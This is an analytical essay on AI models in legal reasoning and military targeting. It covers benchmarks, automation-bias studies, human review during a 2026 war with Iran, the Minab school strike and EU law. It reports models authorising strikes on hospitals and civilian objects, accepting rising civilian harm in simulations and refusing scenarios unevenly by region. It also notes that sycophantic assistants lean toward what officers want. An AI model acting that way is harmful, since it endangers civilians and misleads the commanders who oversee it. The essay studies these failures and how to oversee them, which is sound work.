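This is the best evidence so far for MacIntosh's claim that machines could apply law more impartially than people do. But the comparison with human judges is weak, because each of the experiment's eight versions had only seven or eight judges, who had 50 minutes to decide an imaginary case.

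A bigger difficulty is how the experiment scored answers under South Dakota's standard. It treated the standard as a rule by counting only the state where both people lived as correct, based on earlier cases and an authoritative summary of the law. But as Posner and Saran acknowledge, a judge who gave more weight to something else may have been using the discretion that a standard allows. The two states' tests also differ in content, not only in vagueness, so the experiment cannot show how much difference vagueness makes.

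It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer in the war-crimes appeal, because the real tribunal ruled both ways. Its appeal judges acquitted Perišić in 2013 for lack of proof of specific direction, but in another case in 2014 they ruled that the law did not require such proof. GPT-4o followed whichever precedent it was given, which suggests that it was not simply repeating the real outcome from its training data. But choosing between the two rulings would have been a harder test of interpretation than following the one it was given.

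The models also worked from facts that someone else had already established. In the van case, much of the problem is that nobody knows what is in the crates.

Posner does not conclude that machines should replace judges. In an April lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are also strict about rules and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Experienced judges may depart from the formal law because they can see that it would lead to an unjust result. He also doubted that a model's stated reasons drive its decisions. For a close call, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference conflicts with MacIntosh's machine judge, which picks its interpretations at random.

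*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article on using language models to interpret legal texts, makes a more basic objection. It argues that legitimate legal interpretation requires more than putting words on a page, which anyone can do, and that supporters of the technology have no plausible account of what else it requires. A perfect test score would not answer this objection, just as it would not answer Asaro's argument about human judgement.

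### Nine models and 136 battles

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests on the law of war. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. They contain legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites, and military objectives beside protected buildings. In January and February 2026, nine models took the role of a commander and wrote a plan for each scenario. A model's compliance score is the share of the legal problems that it handled without breaking the law.

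| Model | Refused to answer | Identified the legal limit | Complied with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 70.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 30.2% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 28.7% | 35.0% |
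| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

The last three are small models that ran on a gaming laptop, which stood in for front-line equipment with limited computing power. They frequently authorised direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Compressing the models further, to make them faster and save memory, made them much worse. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. An army that issued its soldiers a compressed small model therefore could not rely on the 92 percent figure.

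The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several competing objectives. Disproportionate force was the largest category, at 38 percent of violations across all nine models. But if each model faced the same number of legal problems, the three small ones committed about two-thirds of the violations, so the 38 percent figure may be a poor guide to where the best models go wrong.

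Li and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate is unrelated to how well it complies when it does answer. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but had a lower compliance score. Across the nine models in their table, however, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.7, largely because the small models rarely refused and rarely complied. The pattern of refusals by region is stronger evidence, because those refusals evidently depended more on the subject than on the law. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia.

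Most violations seem to have happened because the model did not identify that a legal limit applied. Five of the models can reason at length before answering, and doing so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5 percent compliance. Li and colleagues suggest telling the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, as a simpler version of the same remedy.

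The models were also tested with bad intelligence. Claude's score for the quality of its tactics fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced 40 percent of it. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the other when they should have become more cautious. These scores measure tactics, not legality, but the same tendency would defeat the doubt rule. If one source says that the van's crates hold shells and another says that they hold pipes, the commander should be in doubt, but she won't know about the conflict if the model drops the second source without telling her.

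### Choosing targets turn after turn

In WARBENCH, models produce one plan per scenario, but a model advising a headquarters would make recommendations throughout a war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in conflict and chose their actions over several turns.

All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's measure of this, a simulated casualty value, rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

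GPT-4o followed precedent faithfully in the war-crimes appeal, where it had the statute, a precedent, both sides' arguments and one legal question to answer. In the simulations, the same model had to manage a conflict, and the law was only one consideration. A model that knows a rule when asked about it evidently won't always apply it while pursuing another goal. All three models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models, but the contrast is a reason to test models in the role they would actually have.

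Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct answers. This matters little for strikes on civilian objects, which the law forbids, but it matters more for the casualty values. A rise from 16.5 to 27.7 could mean that the models were applying the law less carefully or that the targets were more valuable later in the crisis. The measure leaves out military advantage, as did the directive that allowed five expected deaths per strike. Drinkall also concludes that an army choosing a model is choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, because the models differ so much. This holds whichever explanation of the rise is correct.

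### Who wrote the right answers?

For WARBENCH, three military law experts turned each legal principle into a checklist. They defined proportionality as a comparison of expected advantage and expected harm, based on past cases. Few proportionality cases have ever reached judgment, so the experts must have relied heavily on their own views. Three AI models, all among the nine being tested, then used the checklists to grade the plans and settled the legal questions by majority vote.

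Li and colleagues checked this method by comparing AI graders with human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, five models matched the experts' consensus 88.9 percent of the time on average and judged 6.2 percent of the lawful decisions unlawful. When the same models relied on their own legal judgement, agreement fell to 71.1 percent, and they judged 20 percent of the lawful decisions unlawful. The difference in accuracy is only about five scenarios. Still, this small experiment is more relevant to the dispute over a ban than the headline scores are, because a model without a checklist has to work out what the law requires. The 92 percent score measures compliance with a version of the law that three people had already made exact.

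It is unclear how far other military lawyers would accept that version, since the ICRC's experts made little progress on the word "excessive". A consensus also hides how much the experts disagreed before reaching it.

Disagreement among lawyers makes a model's score harder to interpret. Suppose three military lawyers assess 100 strikes. They agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. If researchers treat the majority view as correct, the average lawyer scores 90 percent, since each split leaves one of them in the minority. A model that got the 70 easy cases right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 85 percent. A newer version that scored 92 percent might have better judgement, or its views might just be closer to those of the two lawyers who happened to agree, so its score would not be evidence that it knew the law better than the panel.

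Researchers in other areas of law have the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional criminal cases with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. Averaging makes some sense for prison terms, but not for whether a strike is lawful, because that question has only two possible answers.

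Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, had human rights lawyers and other professionals from around the world annotate realistic scenarios. Models had to reason about the obligations involved and then propose remedies. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, and accuracy on individual tasks from 0.025 to 0.774, far below the perfect scores in the car-crash case. Part of the gap may come from the grading, since a question about remedies can have several good answers, but perfect scores on one kind of legal question do not carry over to every other kind.

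A score can still be useful where experts differ, as long as it doesn't measure agreement with a single answer. Researchers could ask a large panel of military lawyers about each strike and check whether the model's answer falls within the range the lawyers consider reasonable. This would fit the law, which already allows reasonable commanders to disagree.

Testers could also check a model's consistency, which needs no answer key. Changing the van driver's nationality should not change the verdict. Raising the expected deaths from four to twelve, with everything else the same, should never make a strike more acceptable. A model should also give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose work Posner and Saran discuss, asked three earlier models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, to decide hypothetical disputes. Some gave inconsistent answers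 to up to half of the questions, even at a setting meant to minimise randomness.

A model could pass all these tests and still accept too many civilian deaths every time. Someone has to decide how many deaths are too many, because experiments can only show how many the model accepts.

### Following a rule and merely complying with it

Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow abstract rules because they do it so easily. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he identifies three difficulties for a machine.

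Legal rules range from almost as exact as a computer command to nearly as general as a moral principle, and they can permit or forbid. Their wording is also vague. Article 57 requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions", so what they must do depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", whose meaning may differ between communities. Schieman compares this to telling a child not to hit people, a rule with exceptions for self-defence that a parent would struggle to list in full.

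Rules also depend on other rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination in wartime, though few people would guess that from the text. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that appeared to be evacuating the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier has to reconcile those rules with the Geneva Conventions, whose protection for medical transport relies on markings but is meant to help the wounded.

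Schieman wrote when ChatGPT was new, and he allowed that progress might come sooner than anyone could reasonably expect, as it did. Current models can read both exact and abstract rules, and GPT-5 worked through the full texts of the statutes and cases in the car-crash dispute without a mistake. His claim that machines struggle beyond their training data also looks much weaker now. Vagueness remains a problem, but largely because lawyers have not settled what the words mean, which models cannot resolve by reading better.

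Schieman's reply has held up better against the objection that an army only needs machines that comply with the law, whether or not they follow it in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy with this but points out that people comply with many rules by accident. A machine that learned from examples of lawful conduct might learn only that attacking civilians is wrong other things being equal, not that it is always forbidden. The two rules would produce the same behaviour until the stakes were high enough.

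There is a hint of this in WARBENCH, where all nine models scored higher for complying with legal limits than for identifying them. This suggests that some of the lawful plans came from models that had not mentioned the relevant law. Drinkall's models accepted more civilian harm later in a crisis, as one would expect if their limits were flexible. Neither result is conclusive. Current models can state the absolute rule, but only tests under pressure can show whether they keep to it.

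None of these experiments tested a model from the autumn of 2026. Results in this field date quickly, and Posner and Saran write that "what was true of LLMs just months ago is no longer true". The newest models would probably score higher on questions with a clear answer, but in hard cases someone would still have to decide which answers count as correct.

### Humans against machines

Comparing the judges' 52 percent with GPT-5's 100 treats humans and AI as alternative decision-makers. Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock, both international law researchers, think this is the wrong comparison for war. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025) summarises their argument. People who set humans against AI assume that one or the other does the work, but in practice soldiers and software work together and each changes what the other does. Common measures of "better", such as speed and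 accuracy, can also create false expectations about how a system will perform in a real war. Klonowska and Woodcock want lawyers to examine in detail how people and machines interact before judging whether an attack complied with the law.

In the van example, a model's skill with the doubt rule doesn't help if the officer has already resolved the doubt in the way she words her question. The model may also lean towards the answer she seems to want. Jonathan Kwik warns that sycophantic AI assistants could be dangerous on the battlefield. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss both problems.

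Some comparisons can still be useful despite the objection. WARBENCH scored nine models and no human commanders, so it can't show whether 92 percent is better or worse than an ordinary headquarters would manage. An army could give the same scenarios to one group of officers with the software and another without it, under the same time pressure, and have military lawyers assess the results without knowing which group produced them. That would compare the two ways of running a headquarters that an army has to choose between.

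## Does human approval keep the decision in human hands?

Supporters of a ban, supporters of automation and defenders of existing law all rely at some point on a person to make the decision. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval alone may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

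Suppose the van appears on the commander's screen with a score of 82 and a button marked "approve". Pressing the button is a legal judgement if she knows what makes the van a military objective, has thought about the clinic, and would refuse if the facts were different, but it is a formality if she would have pressed it whatever the file contained. You can't tell which from her approval rate, because an officer who approves 99 targets out of 100 may be careless or may have received 99 valid ones.

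A commander doesn't have to check every fact herself. Commanders have long relied on analysts to identify buildings and on engineers to estimate how far a blast will reach. This works if somebody has checked each fact and the commander knows who did it and when. It works less well if she sees a single entry that combines the work of many people and programs, some of it years old.

### Spotting enemy aircraft

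Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, algorithm aversion. It is also dangerous in targeting, since a person who wrongly overrules the software may hit a target that it had correctly identified as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice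 was right.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was highest, at 25 percent, among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and lowest, at 16 percent, among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them careful.

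But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was good. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to follow the advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows AI advice than about who trusts AI too much.

In a follow-up that comes closer to the military question, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

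| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error when the advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They suggest that cadets are much less prone to automation bias than their civilian peers. Kahn and colleagues think training may be the reason, though their experiment cannot prove it. The cadets' raw figure comes from only 20 errors.

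The last row probably exaggerates how much good advice both groups rejected. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would produce about 524 trials in total, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who had the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

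Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of people ignoring good advice. They say the Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Other accounts emphasise how the system's changing track numbers confused the crew. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a rule that told crews to trust the machine less might have made the mistake more likely.

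Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested adviser more would be good judgement in an army with honest testing. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more reliable than the other. Deferring to a vendor's label protects an officer only to the extent that the label is accurate.

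These findings are hard to apply to a headquarters at war. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". No lives depended on the answers. Participants also committed to an answer before receiving advice, whereas an officer using Maven often sees the yellow box first and may never form her own view. Much of the advice in the experiment was wrong, which would help keep them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a targeting program could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

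An army can also produce the same result without any bias in its officers, if its procedures tell them to accept the software's output. Kahn and colleagues suspect that this better explains Lavender. They think the reports that officers had only seconds to check a target were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Whether or not those reports were right, training individual officers to be more sceptical would not have changed much.

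### A thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known test of human review at this speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets attacked by American forces in the first 38 days, which works out at about 340 a day.

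Nobody has published how many military lawyers reviewed these targets or how long they spent, but we can work out how many hours a given standard of review would have needed. The table assumes that one lawyer reviews each target once and works a 12-hour shift without a break.

| Time per target | Lawyer-hours for 1,000 targets | Lawyers needed that day | Lawyer-hours for 13,000 targets | Lawyers needed each day for 38 days |
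|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 | 2 | 217 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 21 | 3,250 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 84 | 13,000 | 29 |

The American armed forces could have assigned this many lawyers. Twenty-one, doing nothing else, could have spent a quarter of an hour on every target on the first day, so the table cannot show that review was a formality. But a promise of human review means very little without a staffing figure, because either two lawyers or 84 could have "reviewed" the whole list.

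The first day may also have been less demanding than it looks, because an air force can prepare the opening strikes of a war long in advance, and a lawyer could have spent hours reviewing a single target months earlier. Reports of those 24 hours differ. O'Connor writes that forces struck more than 1,000 targets, while Just Security writes that the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000, ten times what it could have processed in that time before Maven. The pace is less worrying if officers were only carrying out strikes that lawyers had already examined than if the software was producing new targets for officers to judge that day.

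Reviewing targets in advance also carries a risk, because a building can change after the lawyer has looked at it. In the ICRC's view, the duty to verify continues until the attack, so 1,000 old reviews would need 1,000 fresh checks. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made".

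Congress apparently knows little more than the public does. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports on this lack of knowledge and quotes Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, who is confident that there is a human in the loop. He may well be right, but that would be true even if the person spent only one minute on each target.

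By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. When targets ran short in Gaza, according to one Israeli officer, the army lowered Lavender's threshold. There is no public evidence that the United States did anything similar, but a reviewer's willingness to refuse a target matters most when targets are scarce.

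### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been part of the base.

Sources disagree about how many people died. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In every account, most of the dead were children.

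President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same day that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

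Later reports made this look less like simple bad luck. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike and written a note, but investigators found that others had missed it because the military's systems did not share data. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before using it, and that this contributed directly to the strike, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

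The Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November, O'Connor reported. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Almost everything public about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

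Their accounts of AI's role differ. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same, citing its own sources. But Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes reported by the media.

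These accounts could all be partly true. People failed to update the record, and software may then have added the outdated record to a target list faster than anyone could check it. Nobody has said publicly whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether it displayed the age of the data, or how long anyone spent looking at the file. Minab is therefore not proof that AI chose to bomb a school or that AI had nothing to do with it.

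Whatever the software did, the mistake does not seem to have been about the meaning of the law. A school full of children is clearly a civilian object. But if a file describes the building as part of a naval base, a competent lawyer will probably approve the strike, and so will a language model with a perfect score on WARBENCH. The expected civilian harm in such a file might be close to zero, so the strike would also pass the proportionality test. The doubt rule would not help much either, because nothing in the file would raise a doubt.

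The law addresses this kind of failure through the duty to verify. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The analyst's note and the reported warnings strengthen that argument, because it is hard to claim that a check was not feasible when people were asking for it. It is less clear which individual was at fault. The officer who approved the strike may never have seen the note, and the people who knew about the old data may have had no part in the approval.

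An army that strikes more targets will make more errors like this one even if its error rate stays the same. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, an army that strikes 100 targets a day will make such a mistake about every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will make it about once a day. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error.

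### Giving people time to think

The case for software is that people often did this work badly because they did too much of it by hand. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, the Pentagon's AI chief recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies (Stanley, 2026). An analyst in the fifteenth hour of such a day is too tired to be good at upholding the law of war. If Maven finds the vehicles, she can spend her time working out what they are.

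The Pentagon also insists that people make the final decisions. Cooper said in March that the tools let "our leaders" make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. This is a reasonable military aim, but a commander may need longer to verify a school than the enemy's speed allows.

The most striking evidence that software could help comes from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre built a prototype AI assistant to help staff analyse information about civilians, such as where they are and which sites they use. During an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, civil affairs staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used a pilot version connected to Maven. The assistant cut the time they needed to validate this information by 97 percent, and three other corps asked for improved versions.

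At that rate, a ten-hour check would take 18 minutes, and the same staff could check 33 times as many sites. Such checks might have saved the school. But the report does not give the original time, the number of checks, or how often the faster answers were right. It describes the benefit as freeing staff for "other tasks". If they use the time that way, they will check no more sites than before, and a commander who hears that checks now take minutes may see a reason to raise the tempo.

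The Army could measure the assistant's accuracy fairly cheaply by putting sites that have changed use into an exercise, including a few schools still labelled as barracks, and comparing how many of these sites the staff find with and without the assistant. Shoker and Dorsey point out that the result would depend heavily on the setting, since a tool that works with good maps of one country may fail with poor maps of another.

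The Pentagon cut most of the centre's staff in 2025. It also ended a separate project to build a shared platform for data on civilian harm. Lewis thinks the lack of follow-up is the biggest danger. He considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a human or a machine decides, because without those checks an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He adds that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

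### What a genuine review needs

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the target. An isolated radar station may take five minutes, while the van beside the clinic could take an hour of watching. An army can limit new strikes to what its reviewers can handle, rather than rushing reviews to match the number of available missiles. Twenty lawyers working 12-hour shifts could review 960 targets a day at 15 minutes each, or 240 at an hour each. Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to go faster, especially under fire, but they would at least have to decide which targets could safely get less attention.

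She also needs information from a source independent of the recommendation. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after enactment, except in missile defence. The idea is sensible, but the wording might not have saved the school, because an old entry in an intelligence database is a non-AI source. Checking Maven against the database that supplied its data would only have confirmed the mistake. A recent photograph from a source that had not contributed to the file would have been a better test. The screen should also show the date of every important fact, so that a reviewer can see if nobody has looked at a building for ten years.

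The aircraft experiments, in which participants had to give their own answer before they received advice, suggest another safeguard. An army could show an officer the pictures and intercepts first, ask whether she thinks the target is lawful, and only then reveal the score. This would be too slow for defending against incoming missiles and probably for some counterfire, but it would work for most strikes on buildings. It would also produce a record of how often people and software disagreed and which turned out to be right.

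Time and information are little use to a reviewer who can't stop a strike. If CNN's sources are right, people did warn about the old intelligence and senior officials bypassed them. A reviewer's refusal should stop a strike until a named superior overrules it and writes down why. Reviewers must also be safe from punishment for refusing, which they may doubt in a force whose defence secretary has removed senior lawyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has published a letter asking Congress to require that an operator have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The letter could also have asked for operators to have enough authority to refuse a strike.

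Finally, she should record her reasons, not just "Approved, score 82." A useful entry for the van would state when the crew last saw it, what the men loaded at the farm, what the commander thought was in the crates, and why she considered the danger to the clinic acceptable. Such entries would help an investigator tell a reasonable mistake from a failure to look. At one minute each, they would have taken 217 hours for 13,000 targets, which is not much for a campaign of that size.

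Written reasons can also become a formality, particularly if a language model drafts them and the officer only signs. To test whether reviewers read the files, an army could plant a few false targets among the real ones, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans to test their screeners. One file might contain a school with an old military label and a recent photograph of children in the yard. If reviewers approve it, their approval is not protecting anyone. The army would have to block the planted files from ever reaching a weapon, and officers would have to know that they were being tested but not when.

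## Where courts and civilian law have drawn the line

Like armies, banks have people approve software's recommendations on loans, and some courts and arbitrators now do the same with legal reasoning. Civilian law has therefore had to decide when a person's approval is enough, and which kinds of legal work a machine may do.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A bank might hope to avoid the rule by buying a score from another company and having its own staff make the final decision.

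That arrangement reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how much each counted. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

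The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. The judges reasoned that people like OQ would otherwise have no protection. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

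The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions: a contract requires the automated decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

### If a target score were a credit score

The GDPR does not cover military targeting, but the CJEU's reasoning is easy to apply to it. The Israeli military's description of its system as "simply a database" resembles SCHUFA's defence. Under the CJEU's approach, what officers did with the output would matter more than the label. If they attacked almost everyone above the cut-off after a twenty-second check, the score itself would count as the decision.

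Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same target score could therefore count as a decision in one headquarters and advice in another. This would help define the word "basis" in the moratorium Human Rights Watch wants, because an investigator could ask how often officers departed from the score.

The overall approval rate would not show whether officers defer to the score. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, and 50 of their files contain good evidence that the person is a civilian. Officers who reject 45 of those 50 and approve everyone else have an approval rate of 95.5 percent. Officers who reject only five have a rate of 99.5 percent. Both rates look like rubber-stamping, but only the second group defers to the score. An investigator would have to look at the files where the score conflicts with the other evidence.

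If the score did decide, the people who built it would owe an explanation, as SCHUFA does. That would help a commander who can tell a lawyer only that the score was 82. But an army could not provide the safeguards that Article 22 requires, because nobody on a target list can dispute his score or ask for a human to intervene. An army that strictly followed the CJEU's approach therefore could not use a target score that plays a determining role, though it could still use one that officers regularly overruled.

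### High-risk but legal

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, including predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. European police therefore may not use AI to treat someone as a likely criminal just because he resembles criminals. The comparison with Lavender is not exact, because Lavender reportedly estimated whether a person already belonged to an armed group.

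The EU AI Act allows AI that helps judges, but classes a system as "high-risk" if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The supplier then has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and be aware of automation bias. Suppliers of court software check their own compliance, much as states do in weapons reviews.

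The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what the high-risk category covers. The table adds rough military counterparts, which the Act does not regulate.

| Court software | Status under the Act | Military counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Searches case law by keyword | Not high-risk | Searching the Law of War Manual |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk | Transcribing intercepted calls |
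| Suggests how precedents apply to the facts | High-risk | Advising whether a strike is lawful |
| Drafts a judgment | High-risk | Drafting the legal reasons for a strike |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt | Checking a commander's written reasons for gaps |

Armies could use some of the Commission's reasoning. Software that recommends whether a court should admit a case does not qualify for the Act's exemptions, even if court staff later review its recommendations. The Commission also assesses connected modules together. A tool that extracts facts might be exempt by itself, but not if it feeds another tool that finds similar cases and a third that suggests the outcome. By the same logic, a reviewer of Maven would assess everything from the first yellow box to the ranked list of weapons.

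The Commission is less concerned about software that builds a timeline from the evidence, which it treats as only organising the material. But if the timeline leaves out a phone call, the judge may never learn about it. A targeting file that left out an analyst's note would cause the same problem.

The EU AI Act's clearest statement about human judges is in *Recital 61*, which says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but do not create duties by themselves. The phrase is also vague, since a judge who skims and signs a machine's draft could claim to have driven the decision.

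Suppliers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Some courts may have until 2 August 2030, the deadline Cooley lists for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, although in the 2024 text that date was for systems already on the market.

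Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's recitals justify this partly by calling international law the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Act's detailed rules therefore cover software that helps a judge settle a small claim but not software that helps an officer choose targets, which is left to the law of war, where no rules deal specifically with AI.

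### Judges who ask chatbots

Some US judges have started using chatbots before anyone has agreed on rules. The best-known example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a federal appeal in the Eleventh Circuit. A man had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden, and the family sued after a child was hurt on it. He wanted his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word.

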